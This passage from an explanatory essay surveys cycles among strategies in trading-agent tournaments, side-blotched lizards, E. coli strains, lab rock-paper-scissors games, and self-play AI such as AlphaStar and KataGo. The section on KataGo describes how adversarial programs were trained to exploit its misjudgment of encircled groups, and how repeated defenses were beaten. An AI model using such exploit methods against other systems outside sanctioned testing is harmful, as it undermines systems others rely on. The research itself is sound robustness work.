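Later researchers kept looking for a strategy that would beat all the others. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019) traces this search. ZIP and GD appeared in the late 1990s. IBM researchers then extended GD into GDX, and wrote in 2002 that it "may offer the best performance of any published" strategy of its kind. In 2006 Perukrishnen Vytelingum introduced Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), which estimates the equilibrium price from recent trades, measures how much prices vary around that estimate, and checks whether it could trade profitably at that price. In tests published up to 2011, AA beat ZIP, GDX and human traders, and its supporters made the same claim for it that the IBM researchers had made for GDX, in nearly the same words.

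Daniel Vach questioned this in a 2015 master's thesis, summarized by Snashall and Cliff, in which he varied the proportions of the strategies. When one trader in six used ZIP and the rest used AA, ZIP traders made 99.5% of their expected profit and AA traders 88.5%. GDX beat AA when at most half of the traders used it, but not when two thirds or more did. That is negative frequency dependence, as in Hawk–Dove, and selection would push a market with only those two strategies towards a mixture. Vach also tried 25 different proportions of all three strategies. GDX came first in 14, AA in 10 and ZIP in one.

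Dave Cliff of the University of Bristol, who had invented ZIP and co-written one of the papers that declared AA the best, then tested AA much more thoroughly. *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* reports over 3.4 million simulated sessions. Cliff compared a lightly modified AA with ZIP and two very simple strategies, ZIC and Shaver. ZIC picks random prices but never trades at a loss. Shaver improves on the best current price by one cent, if it can do so without making a loss. With 16 buyers and 16 sellers, there are 969 possible proportions of the four strategies, and Cliff simulated each one 100 times.

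In markets with a steady equilibrium price, all four strategies earned about the same. Cliff attributes Shaver's success to its use of prices that other traders have worked out. AA and ZIP traders post a sensible price, and Shaver immediately beats it by one cent. Kaplan's program also benefits from others' prices, but it doesn't post its own until it is ready to trade.

Cliff then made the equilibrium price follow real price movements of six assets, including IBM shares and crude oil. AA came third, well behind ZIP and Shaver. Cliff concluded that AA's design fits the traditional laboratory market, where the equilibrium price stays fixed for long periods and only occasionally jumps. This change to the market was enough to move AA out of first place, as was Vach's change to the mix of traders.

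Cliff also plotted the profits of AA traders and ZIP traders against each strategy's share of the market. The two earned about the same as minorities, but as majorities AA traders earned significantly more than ZIP traders. AA therefore seems to do best when it is common, but this compares AA traders in a market that is mostly AA with ZIP traders in a market that is mostly ZIP. It doesn't show that AA traders out-earn ZIP traders in the same market, which decides whether AA spreads.

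### What an average over all mixes can show

Cliff hadn't tested AA against GDX, so Snashall and Cliff did, in more than a million sessions. The other two of the four strategies were ASAD, a version of ZIP that also reacts to sudden price changes, and either ZIP itself or ZIC. The table shows the profit of AA and GDX as a percentage of the expected amount, averaged over all proportions of the four strategies. A figure can exceed 100 because a strategy can take profit that other traders would have earned at the equilibrium price.

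| Market | Other strategies | AA | GDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady price, all orders renewed together | ASAD, ZIP | 99.73 | 98.85 |
| Steady price, all orders renewed together | ASAD, ZIC | 95.14 | 95.82 |
| Steady price, orders arriving at random | ASAD, ZIP | 99.01 | 99.87 |
| Steady price, orders arriving at random | ASAD, ZIC | 95.28 | 98.19 |
| Changing price | ASAD, ZIP | 89.98 | 93.82 |
| Changing price | ASAD, ZIC | 85.10 | 89.78 |

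In the top two rows, replacing ZIP with ZIC changed the winner. ASAD and ZIP behave almost identically when the price is steady, so the top row had two near-copies of one strategy. Snashall and Cliff describe AA as the best overall in the third row too, but GDX did better on average there. The evidence for GDX over AA is much clearer when the price changes. GDX led in all 18 of those comparisons, and 16 of the differences were statistically significant.

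Snashall and Cliff averaged over all proportions to remove the effect of the mix. But the result still depends on how the proportions are weighted, and their average counts each one equally, including markets where most traders bid at random. GDX's lead is therefore good evidence that it is the better choice for someone who doesn't know what the other traders are using. It doesn't show that GDX earns more than AA in every mix, and Vach had found ten proportions in which AA came first.

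Phelps and colleagues argue that in many markets it is more useful to ask which strategies traders are likely to adopt than to search for one that does well against all opponents. Traders who can see that random bidding loses money will stop doing it, so markets in which most traders use ZIC should become rare. Weighting each mix of strategies by how often it occurs could then change how the strategies rank on average.

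Backtesting, which means testing a program on past prices, avoids this problem only by leaving out the opponents, since recorded prices can't change in response to the program's trades. *FinEvo* (2026) instead has trading strategies compete in a simulated double auction with a 0.5% charge on each trade, so a strategy's profit depends on its competitors as well as its costs.

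## Cycles among lizards, bacteria and people in the laboratory

Two trading strategies that each do better when rare can settle into a mixture. Three strategies that beat one another in a circle can either settle into a mixture or keep taking turns as the most common. The outcome depends on how large the gain from winning is compared with the loss from losing. Biologists have looked for such cycles among lizards and bacteria, and economists have set them up in the laboratory with people playing for money.

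### Why some cycles die out

Suppose that in rock–paper–scissors a win is worth $w$, a loss is worth $-l$ and a draw is worth nothing. The Nash equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time, whatever $w$ and $l$ are. We can track whether a population moves towards this equilibrium with the product $P = x_1x_2x_3$, where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the shares of the population playing each move. This product is largest when the shares are equal and falls to zero if any move dies out.

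The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = (Ax)_1 + (Ax)_2 + (Ax)_3 - 3\bar a .$$

Every opponent, whatever it plays, gives a win to one strategy, a loss to another and a draw to the third, so the three payoffs always add up to $w - l$. The average payoff $\bar a$ is $(w-l)(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1)$, because only meetings between different strategies produce a win and a loss. Putting these in and rearranging gives

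$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{w-l}{2}\left[(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_2-x_3)^2 + (x_3-x_1)^2\right].$$

The bracket is never negative, so $P$ rises and the population's loops shrink when $w > l$, while $P$ falls and the loops widen when $w < l$.

A small difference is enough. Near the equilibrium, each trip round the cycle multiplies the population's distance from it by

$$\exp\left(\frac{2\pi\,(l-w)}{\sqrt3\,(l+w)}\right).$$

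If a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 1.1, a small disturbance grows by about 19% per trip around the cycle and is more than five times as large after ten trips. If a win adds 1.1 and a loss subtracts 1, the disturbance shrinks by about 16% per trip and is less than a fifth of its original size after ten.

### Throat colors of side-blotched lizards

Male side-blotched lizards, a small species from western North America, have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow males hold no territory, but they look like females and sneak onto other males' territories to mate. Orange males can overpower blue ones, but they hold too much territory to watch, so yellow males do well among them. Blue males guard well enough to keep yellow males out.

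Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed one lizard population on a 250-meter sandstone outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995. Lively told Zimmer (2026) that the two were puzzling over the results in a coffee shop when Sinervo jumped up and shouted, "It's rock-paper-scissors!" Their 1996 paper became a standard case, and Hilbe (2025) uses it as the first example in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*.

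Sinervo and Lively marked between 62 and 127 males a year and mapped where each one lived from daily sightings. They estimated a male's fitness by counting the females whose home ranges overlapped his. A female counted fully if no other male's range overlapped hers, and in part if others did. They then calculated how each extra neighbor of a given color changed a male's estimated fitness.

Males of each color had more females when they had more neighbors of one other color, and these advantages formed a cycle. In 1993, an orange male had 1.10 more females to himself for each blue neighbor. In 1992, a yellow male had 0.23 more females to himself and shared 0.54 more for each orange neighbor. A blue male shared 0.25 more females for each yellow neighbor.

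How much these advantages mattered depended on how many neighbors of each color a male had. In 1993, orange males had only 0.09 blue neighbors on average, so their large advantage over blue males gained each of them about a tenth of a female. In 1995, they had 2.25 yellow neighbors on average and lost 0.55 shared females to each, about 1.2 in all. The most common color changed accordingly, from blue in 1991 to orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

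This was the expected order, but the study covered only one cycle in one place. No color had a clear advantage in 1992 or 1993, even though the frequencies were changing. The study also estimated fitness by counting nearby females, not offspring. Zamudio and Sinervo later looked at paternity, and *Rock, paper, scissors, lizard* (Genome Biology, 2000) reports that they too found each tactic strong against one rival and weak against the other.

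### Changing the mix in the wild

Observation alone can't show whether the mix of colors or something else, such as the weather, drives the changes. So in 1999 Sinervo's group released lizards bred from laboratory crosses on three other outcrops, making a different color gene the most common on each. The starting shares were 52% for orange, 44% for blue and 56% for yellow.

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, analyzed the yearly counts from these three populations and the original one, up to 2013. They assumed that each color's share followed the replicator equation in yearly steps, the rule Axelrod used for his simulated generations, and estimated the payoff matrix that best fitted the changes. The matrix has the same cycle as before, in which yellow does best against orange, blue against yellow and orange against blue.

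In this matrix, however, each color does worst against its own kind. Any color therefore has an advantage when it is rare, so the mixture is very stable. The model settles at about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. Even if nearly all the lizards start out one color, it gets close to that mixture within five to eight years. Without outside disturbance, the lizards would stop cycling after about one cycle.

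The real population kept cycling every four or five years. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to hot weather and crowding, which affect the colors differently and so move the equilibrium mixture from year to year, before the population can settle at it. Weather also explains why the four populations were rising and falling together within ten generations, despite starting with very different mixes.

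The experiment supports the view that frequency dependence moves each population through the cycle, while weather keeps the cycle going and sets its timing. The evidence for the exact payoffs is weaker, because the full model has 25 free parameters and the data contain only about 65 year-to-year changes.

### Two genetic types and three colors

Friedman and colleagues also assumed, as earlier researchers had, that one gene with three versions determined a male's color. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two versions. They examined the DNA of 44 orange, 45 blue and 20 yellow males. One short region of DNA distinguished orange males from blue ones. It lies next to a gene for an enzyme that helps make both an orange pigment and brain chemicals such as dopamine, which may explain why color and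 behavior are linked.

All 44 orange males had two copies of a version called O, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of a version called B. The yellow males had no version of their own, and 16 of the 20 carried B, like most blue males.

Corl and colleagues concluded that a male with a B turns blue if he wins a territory and becomes a yellow sneaker if he doesn't. Researchers had already seen some yellow males turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory became free. Sinervo and Lively had estimated that throat color was almost entirely inherited, but if Corl and colleagues are right, inheritance mostly determines whether a male is orange.

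The two explanations predict different patterns in the colors from year to year. If each color has its own version of the gene, a rise in one should slightly reduce both others. If blue and yellow males share a version, they should become common in the same years, at the expense of orange. In 14 years of field surveys, blue and yellow did rise and fall together, and both were rare when orange was common. Yellow can still peak while blue is scarce, as in 1993, if unusually few B males win a territory that year.

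Selection therefore acts on two genetic types, one of which plays two strategies depending on circumstances. This makes it easier for all three colors to survive. Corl and colleagues simulated populations of 100 lizards for 1,000 generations, using payoffs from the earlier field studies. With three versions of the gene, at least one disappeared in 91% of the runs. With two versions, and 40% of B males turning yellow, one disappeared in 3% of the runs. When the proportion of B males turning yellow always adjusted to the number of orange males, neither version ever disappeared.

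Some of the simulations with two versions produced no cycle. One produced a six-generation cycle, much closer to the five years seen in the field than the older model's 44 generations. That simulation assumed that more males turn blue than would be best for them, so the match is encouraging but not conclusive. An experiment that raised B males with and without territories would be a more direct test, but according to ExplorersWeb's *New Study Explains Lizard Colors Through the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, the lizards don't develop their throat colors in captivity.

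Few other species have shown the same pattern. In 2007 UC Santa Cruz, where Sinervo worked, announced a similar three-way game in a European lizard, with white-bellied males playing the part of the blue ones. But *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use*, a study of the common wall lizard, did not find behavioral differences between males of different colors.

A new form can end a long-lasting mixture. In *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, Uller and colleagues (2026) found that a recently evolved white-throated form of wall lizard is disrupting a balance between three colors that had lasted about a million years. The replicator equation does not account for new forms like this one.

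### Bacteria that poison their rivals

Alonzo and Calsbeek (2010) name the side-blotched lizard and the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* as the best-known biological cases of strategies that beat one another in a circle. Researchers can't rearrange a lizard population every day, but they can rearrange bacteria by shaking the flask.

Some *E. coli* strains make colicin, a poison that kills related bacteria. A toxic strain carries genes for the poison and for immunity to it. A few of its cells burst and release the poison, which kills sensitive cells nearby. Resistant cells survive because a mutation has changed the surface protein that lets the poison in. That protein also takes up nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. They still grow faster than toxic cells, which are slowed by carrying the poison genes. Toxic cells therefore beat sensitive ones, sensitive cells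 beat resistant ones, and resistant cells beat toxic ones.

In 2002 a team from Stanford and Yale first simulated the three strains on a grid of 250 by 250 points. The program picked points at random. If a point was empty, each strain's chance of filling it equaled that strain's share of the neighborhood. If a point held a cell, the cell's chance of dying was 0.333 if it was toxic and 0.3125 if it was resistant. For a sensitive cell, the chance was 0.25 plus 0.75 times the share of toxic cells in its neighborhood.

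In one version, the neighborhood was the eight surrounding points, so a single toxic neighbor raised a sensitive cell's risk of dying to 0.344, just above the toxic cell's own. Patches of the three strains displaced one another across the grid, and all three survived. In the other version, the neighborhood was the whole grid, as in a well-stirred liquid. Sensitive cells soon died out, and then resistant cells replaced the toxic ones.

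Mixing has this effect because it lets resistant cells benefit from the poison as much as toxic cells do. In a well-stirred population, all strains fill the space that the poison clears in proportion to their shares. Resistant cells also always have a lower risk of death than toxic cells, so the resistant strain strictly dominates the toxic one, and the population cannot settle at any mixture of all three. When neighborhoods are small, the space opens up next to toxic cells, which fill much of it.

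The team then tested this with real bacteria in three environments:

- a shaken flask of liquid, where all the cells mix
- a plate of solid jelly, which they copied onto a fresh plate every day by pressing it on velvet, so that the patches kept their positions
- a plate that they copied in the same way, except that they pressed it on the velvet four times at different angles, which scrambled the patches.

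All three strains remained abundant on the undisturbed plates for the whole week, about 66 generations. In the flask and on the scrambled plates, the toxic and sensitive strains fell below detectable levels, and only the resistant strain remained. Because the two strains also declined on the scrambled plates, the difference between liquid and jelly cannot explain their loss.

The strains' advantages over one another were also much the same in both settings. In head-to-head competition, the resistant strain grew 1.9 times as fast as the toxic one both in liquid and on plates. It grew 59% as fast as the sensitive strain in liquid and 73% as fast on plates. The order of the payoffs stayed the same, and the outcome changed because the bacteria met different neighbors. Skyrms's stag hunters benefited from the same kind of change when they could choose their partners.

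This is strong evidence that local interaction determines whether these three strains coexist, at least in the short run. The team got the same results with other starting proportions and arrangements. They stopped after a week because sensitive cells were producing new resistant mutants, which the model didn't allow for.

Interactions also become less local when organisms move farther. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, point out that earlier models assumed organisms stay put, while real bacteria swim and animals migrate. In their model, species can coexist if they move no more than a certain amount, but more movement has the same effect as stirring, and only one species survives.

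*E. coli* naturally lives in the gut, where conditions differ from those in both a still plate and a shaken flask. In 2004 Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley reported that the three kinds of strain play a similar game in the intestines of living mice. Some other researchers were not convinced, according to The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*. The mouse study is closer to nature than the plate experiments, but it is weaker evidence about why the strains coexist because experimenters can't set the amount of mixing inside an animal.

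### People playing for money

Researchers have to estimate the payoffs for lizards and bacteria, but in a laboratory game they can set them and test directly whether the sizes of wins and losses matter. Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and two colleagues had groups of eight people play 100 rounds of rock–paper–scissors. The payoff was always −1 for a loss, and 0.1, 1 or 3 for a win. As theory predicts, the groups strayed further from playing the three moves equally often when a win was worth only 0.1, but the researchers reported no cycles.

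Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, suspected that playing in rounds was part of the problem, because when everyone moves at once, the population can jump from one side of the equilibrium to the other. They recruited 88 students for 11 sessions of eight. In the main version of the game, players could change their move, or their mixture of moves, at any time during a three-minute period. Each player earned money continuously against the whole group's average play. A colored triangle on the screen showed how much every possible choice would earn at that moment.

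The three games have the same equilibrium, in which a quarter of players choose rock, a quarter choose paper and half choose scissors, and everyone earns 48 points. They differ in how a win and a loss compare with a draw.

| Game | Gain from a win, compared with a draw | Cost of a loss, compared with a draw | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 60, 60, 30 | 12, 12, 6 | spirals in to the equilibrium |
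| Unstable | 12, 12, 6 | 60, 60, 30 | approaches a wide loop |
| Unstable, reversed | 12, 12, 6 | 60, 60, 30 | approaches the same loop in the opposite direction |

When the three wins differ in size, the game is stable if the product of the wins is greater than the product of the losses. In the stable game, the wins multiply to 108,000 and the losses to 864, and in the unstable games these numbers are reversed. The differences are much larger than the 10% in the earlier example. Under the replicator equation, a small disturbance in the stable game should shrink to about a tenth of its size in one cycle.

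One version slowed the population down by moving each player's mixture gradually towards the chosen point, so that going from one pure move to another took ten seconds. Groups in this version typically completed about ten cycles in three minutes. They cycled in the predicted direction, which was the opposite one in the reversed game. In every version, groups strayed further from the equilibrium in the unstable game than in the stable one.

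Play in the stable game did not settle, however. The loops usually became smaller with practice, but then stayed about 0.1 from the equilibrium, on a scale where each share runs from 0 to 1. Cason and colleagues suggest that this happens because people only roughly choose what pays best, and because the population overshoots the equilibrium if many people move a long way at once. In simulations with imprecise players and large steps, even the stable game kept cycling, though less widely than the unstable one. They developed this explanation after seeing the data, so it still needs a separate test.

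Play in the unstable games did not follow the replicator equation either. The equation predicts loops that widen until nearly everyone plays the same move. If players instead switch to whichever move earns the most at the moment, the loops should stop widening at a triangle well inside that limit. The observed loops were smaller than this triangle, as expected if players don't always pick the best move.

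Cason and colleagues found no clear cycle in the stable game when it was played in rounds. They counted how often each group's average crossed a line drawn from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of possible mixtures. Other researchers later corrected two mistakes in the calculation, repeated the count across the whole triangle, and found significant cycles in every version with rounds. Continuous play therefore makes the cycles easier to see but isn't necessary for them.

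The experimenters set the payoffs and had the same groups play different games, so the difference in results between games is good evidence that the sizes of wins and losses control how wide the cycles are. It is less clear whether people would cycle without a screen showing them what pays best.

Average choices over a whole period were close to the Nash equilibrium in all the games, so the cycles don't show up in those averages, but they do show up in earnings. In the unstable games people averaged between 48.8 and 50.7 points, above the 48 they would have earned at the equilibrium, while in the stable game they averaged between 47.6 and 48.0. A draw in the unstable games pays 60, and draws are more frequent when more of the group chooses the same move.

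## Game-playing programs in Go, StarCraft and Exploding Kittens

Each person in the rock–paper–scissors experiments played against seven others, but many game-playing programs learn by playing against only their own strategy. In self-play, a program plays a copy of itself, adjusts its neural network to make winning moves more likely, and repeats this for millions of games against newer and newer copies. *AlphaStar*, a 2019 post by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, mentions an early example, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which IBM researchers developed in 1992. Programs trained by self-play later surpassed the best human players of Go, chess and shogi.

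A copy of the program is a convenient training partner because it is always about as strong as the program itself. But a win against it shows only that the program can beat that one strategy. In DeepMind's rock–paper–scissors example, a program that keeps learning to beat its current copy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, and never improves. DeepMind calls this forgetting, because the program can no longer beat versions it used to beat.

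One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each new version plays against an equal mixture of all the earlier versions. If the first version plays rock and the second plays paper, the third plays paper too, because paper earns 0.5 on average against that mixture and scissors earns 0. The mixture is then one third rock and two thirds paper, and scissors does as well against it as paper, with both earning a third of a point. The program keeps switching moves, but the mixture of all its versions approaches one third of each move, which is the Nash equilibrium.

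Training against earlier versions doesn't correct a mistake that none of them exploits. If only an unusual sequence of moves exploits the mistake, and no version plays that sequence, the program never loses a training game because of the mistake. The replicator equation has the same limitation, since selection can't spread a strategy whose share is zero.

### StarCraft and its league of opponents

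In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how DeepMind dealt with both problems in 2019. StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build armies at the same time and each sees only part of what the other is doing. Many of its strategies beat one another in a cycle, because an army that is strong against one type of unit is weak against another.

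DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate recorded human games, which already put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained in a league, a growing pool of opponents, alongside two kinds of exploiter:

- The main agents trained to beat everyone. They played against themselves and all past players, and most often against the players that gave them the most trouble.
- The main exploiters played only against the current main agents, so they learned whatever worked against those.
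- The league exploiters played against all past players and learned to exploit weaknesses of the league as a whole.

All of them added frozen copies of themselves to the league from time to time, and after 44 days it had almost 900 players. DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to the version that imitated humans so they would find different attacks.

An exploiter only has to play well against its target. DeepMind compares it to a friend who helps a player train by exposing the player's flaws. Ordinary selection would remove such a specialist if it lost to most of the field, but the league keeps it, so the main agents still do some of their training against opponents they handle badly.

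Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in smaller experiments, with one map and one of the game's three playable species. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519 against a set of test opponents. A mixture of self-play and games against past versions reached 1,540, equivalent to winning 53% of games against the self-play program. The two differed much more in forgetting, measured as each program's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This was 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for the methods that used past versions. Fictitious self-play alone avoided forgetting but reached a rating of only 1,143. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

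The final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on StarCraft's public server with each of the three species. It played under an anonymous account against opponents the server chose, and the final test was 30 games per species. Vinyals and colleagues point out that this test doesn't measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes, said he could still spot some weaknesses.

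### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for unpunished mistakes in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo trained by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the top 100 European players. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than any human.

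Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a second program only to beat it. The training resembled KataGo's own, except that the new program played a frozen opponent and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

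The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules gave the attacker more points. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games, although the attacker was trained with only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

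A second attacker, trained against the patched version, found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo rates large groups of its own stones that close into a ring as safe even when the opponent can capture them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell only one move before it lost the group.

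Training this attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. Against the original KataGo it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defense.

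KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues were looking for such a cycle because it shows that the attacker exploits a particular weakness in KataGo rather than simply playing better Go.

KataGo never faced the attacker in self-play, and its average results would hardly reveal the weakness. Suppose it won every game against everyone else and 2.7% of its games against the attacker. If one opponent in a hundred were the attacker, KataGo would still win 99% of its games. It would lose most of its games only if the attacker made up more than half of its opponents.

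Other Go programs share the weakness, and human players can exploit it too. The same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two very strong programs it had never met in training. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other people have since used the method against several leading Go programs.

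### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

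In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense over a longer period and added two of their own. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won against each version.

| Version under attack | Its search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any defense | 4,096 visits | 97% |
| May 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 visits | 47% |
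| December 2023, after more of this training | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| May 2024, after still more | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| A new program with a different kind of network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

Every defense failed against an attacker trained to beat it. The win rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because each attacker had a different amount of training. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits without using rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recovering.

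In each of the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. New versions of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and new attackers usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. The final KataGo was harder to exploit when it searched more. A separately trained attacker with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

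One possible explanation for the ring attack's success is that most strong Go programs used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods and so might misjudge a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly (last row of the table). It reached top human strength but was still vulnerable to the attack. Even the original attacker, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

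That leaves self-play as a likely cause, according to Tseng and colleagues. They suggest that playing a single opponent that judges positions the same way discourages exploration. But every program in these experiments trained mainly by self-play, so the experiments could not compare it with other training methods. Both teams mention a possible solution, training against a population of opponents as AlphaStar did, but neither tried it.

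### Exploding Kittens: who the practice opponents were

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) varied the practice opponents directly in a much smaller game, the two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens. Players take turns drawing from a pile that contains one Exploding Kitten, and whoever draws it without holding a Defuse card loses. Other cards let a player skip a draw, force extra turns on the opponent or cancel the opponent's card. Neither player sees the other's hand, and luck matters a lot.

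Ananda Kumar first trained five specialist programs, each with a different learning algorithm, against an opponent that moved at random. Kumar then ran each of five training recipes twice, using a different algorithm to update the network each time. Most recipes started from a network that had learned to copy existing players and trained it for 1.25 million games in a league.

The league contained fixed opponents, such as the specialists, and snapshots of the learner itself, which it added every 10,000 games. By the end there were about 125 snapshots and at most 30 fixed opponents, so a learner tended to play mostly against its own past. The A-plus recipe added a setting that gave a 40% chance, each time the league picked an opponent, that only fixed ones were eligible. In the last tenth of training, A-plus played 58–60% of its games against fixed opponents, compared with about 30% for the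 two B recipes and 3% for D. Recipe A was identical to A-plus apart from this setting, but Ananda Kumar didn't record how often it played fixed opponents.

The testing took 1,326,300 games. Qualifiers picked ten snapshots from each recipe, and these 50 agents played a round robin with 500 games per pair. The best 20 played another with 2,000 per pair. They also played four outside opponents: a player that moves at random, a bot with hand-written rules, and two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B.

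| Recipe | What the network copied before the league | Agents in the top 20 | Language models' win rate against them | Win rate against random player | Win rate against rule-based bot | Average place in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | five specialists and the rule-based bot | 3 | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | six snapshots of one specialist | 9 | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
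| D | nothing | 2 | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
| B-ppo | six snapshots of another specialist | 1 | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| A | same as A-plus | 5 | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

A-plus did best against all four outsiders, but its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th among the 20 trained agents. A differs from A-plus in only one setting and did worst against the language models. Ananda Kumar argues that an agent that plays mostly against itself gets good at beating opponents that play like it, which are the opponents it meets in a tournament of trained agents, while an agent with more varied practice copes better with unfamiliar play. Ananda Kumar didn't test this by trying other values of the setting.

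A-plus had already trained against two of the outsiders, because the fixed opponents in its league included the rule-based bot and, according to Ananda Kumar's description of the pool, the random player. Only the language models show how it does against unfamiliar opponents. They won half as often against A-plus as against A, over at least 1,200 games for each recipe, and that gap is too large to be luck in the games. It might still be luck in the training, because Ananda Kumar used a single random seed. The three A-plus agents are all snapshots of one run, and the five A agents are also snapshots of a single run.

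The trade-off isn't strict either. The champion of the top 20, from B-grpo, won 92.2% of its games against the language models, and the A-plus agents won 92.5–92.8%. With 400 games each, those four are practically tied. Across all 20 agents, rank against the other trained agents was almost uncorrelated with rank against the language models (−0.12).

The places in the last column also depend on which agents are in the top 20. Nine of the 20 are snapshots from one B-grpo run, so they resemble clones, and every agent from another recipe played nine of its 19 matches against them. A-plus's average of 17.7 therefore depends heavily on how it does against that one run.

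### First by games won, eighth by opponents beaten

Ananda Kumar ranked the agents by Bradley–Terry rating, which depends on the total number of games won, and by match record, which counts the opponents an agent beat in more than half of their games. Ranking by points and ranking by matches won also gave very different results in Axelrod's tournament.

In the round robin of 50 agents, the final version from recipe A won 58.5% of its games and had the highest rating, but it lost to 11 of its 49 opponents and ranked eighth by matches won. A B-grpo snapshot won 57.0% of its games but beat 47 opponents and ranked first. The recipe A agent's win rate ranged from 37% to 76% depending on the opponent, while the B-grpo snapshot's ranged from 49% to 70%.

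When only the top 20 were left, the A agent's win rate dropped to 53.9% and it fell to second by rating. It beat eight opponents easily, winning 64.6% of those games on average, and lost narrowly to the other eleven. Ranked by match results, it came ninth. The agent hadn't changed, but 30 weaker opponents had gone. Harrington's program similarly did worse once the forgiving programs died out.

In the round robin of 50, 15% of the possible trios among the top 20 formed a cycle. Some of these cycles must be due to luck, since an agent that truly wins 52% of its games against a rival would still lose a 500-game match almost one time in five. But luck doesn't explain all of them. In 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error. If the ratings were right about every pair, that should happen in fewer than five.

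Ananda Kumar lists several other limits besides the single seed. Recipes A and B-grpo differ in both the players they copied and the opponents in their leagues, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The learner always moved first in training, but agents took turns moving first in the tests, and the first player wins 63.4% of games. Every recipe had this mismatch, but it may have changed the gaps between them. These limits don't affect the finding that the two ways of ranking disagree, because that finding describes these particular agents and not the recipes.

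### Where cycles are common

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that most games people enjoy have the same overall shape, that of a spinning top. They arrange strategies from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, and the width at each level shows how many strategies beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the very bottom, where strategies have a nearly consistent ranking. It is widest at middling skill, where many styles counter one another, and narrows again near perfect play, where few styles still work.

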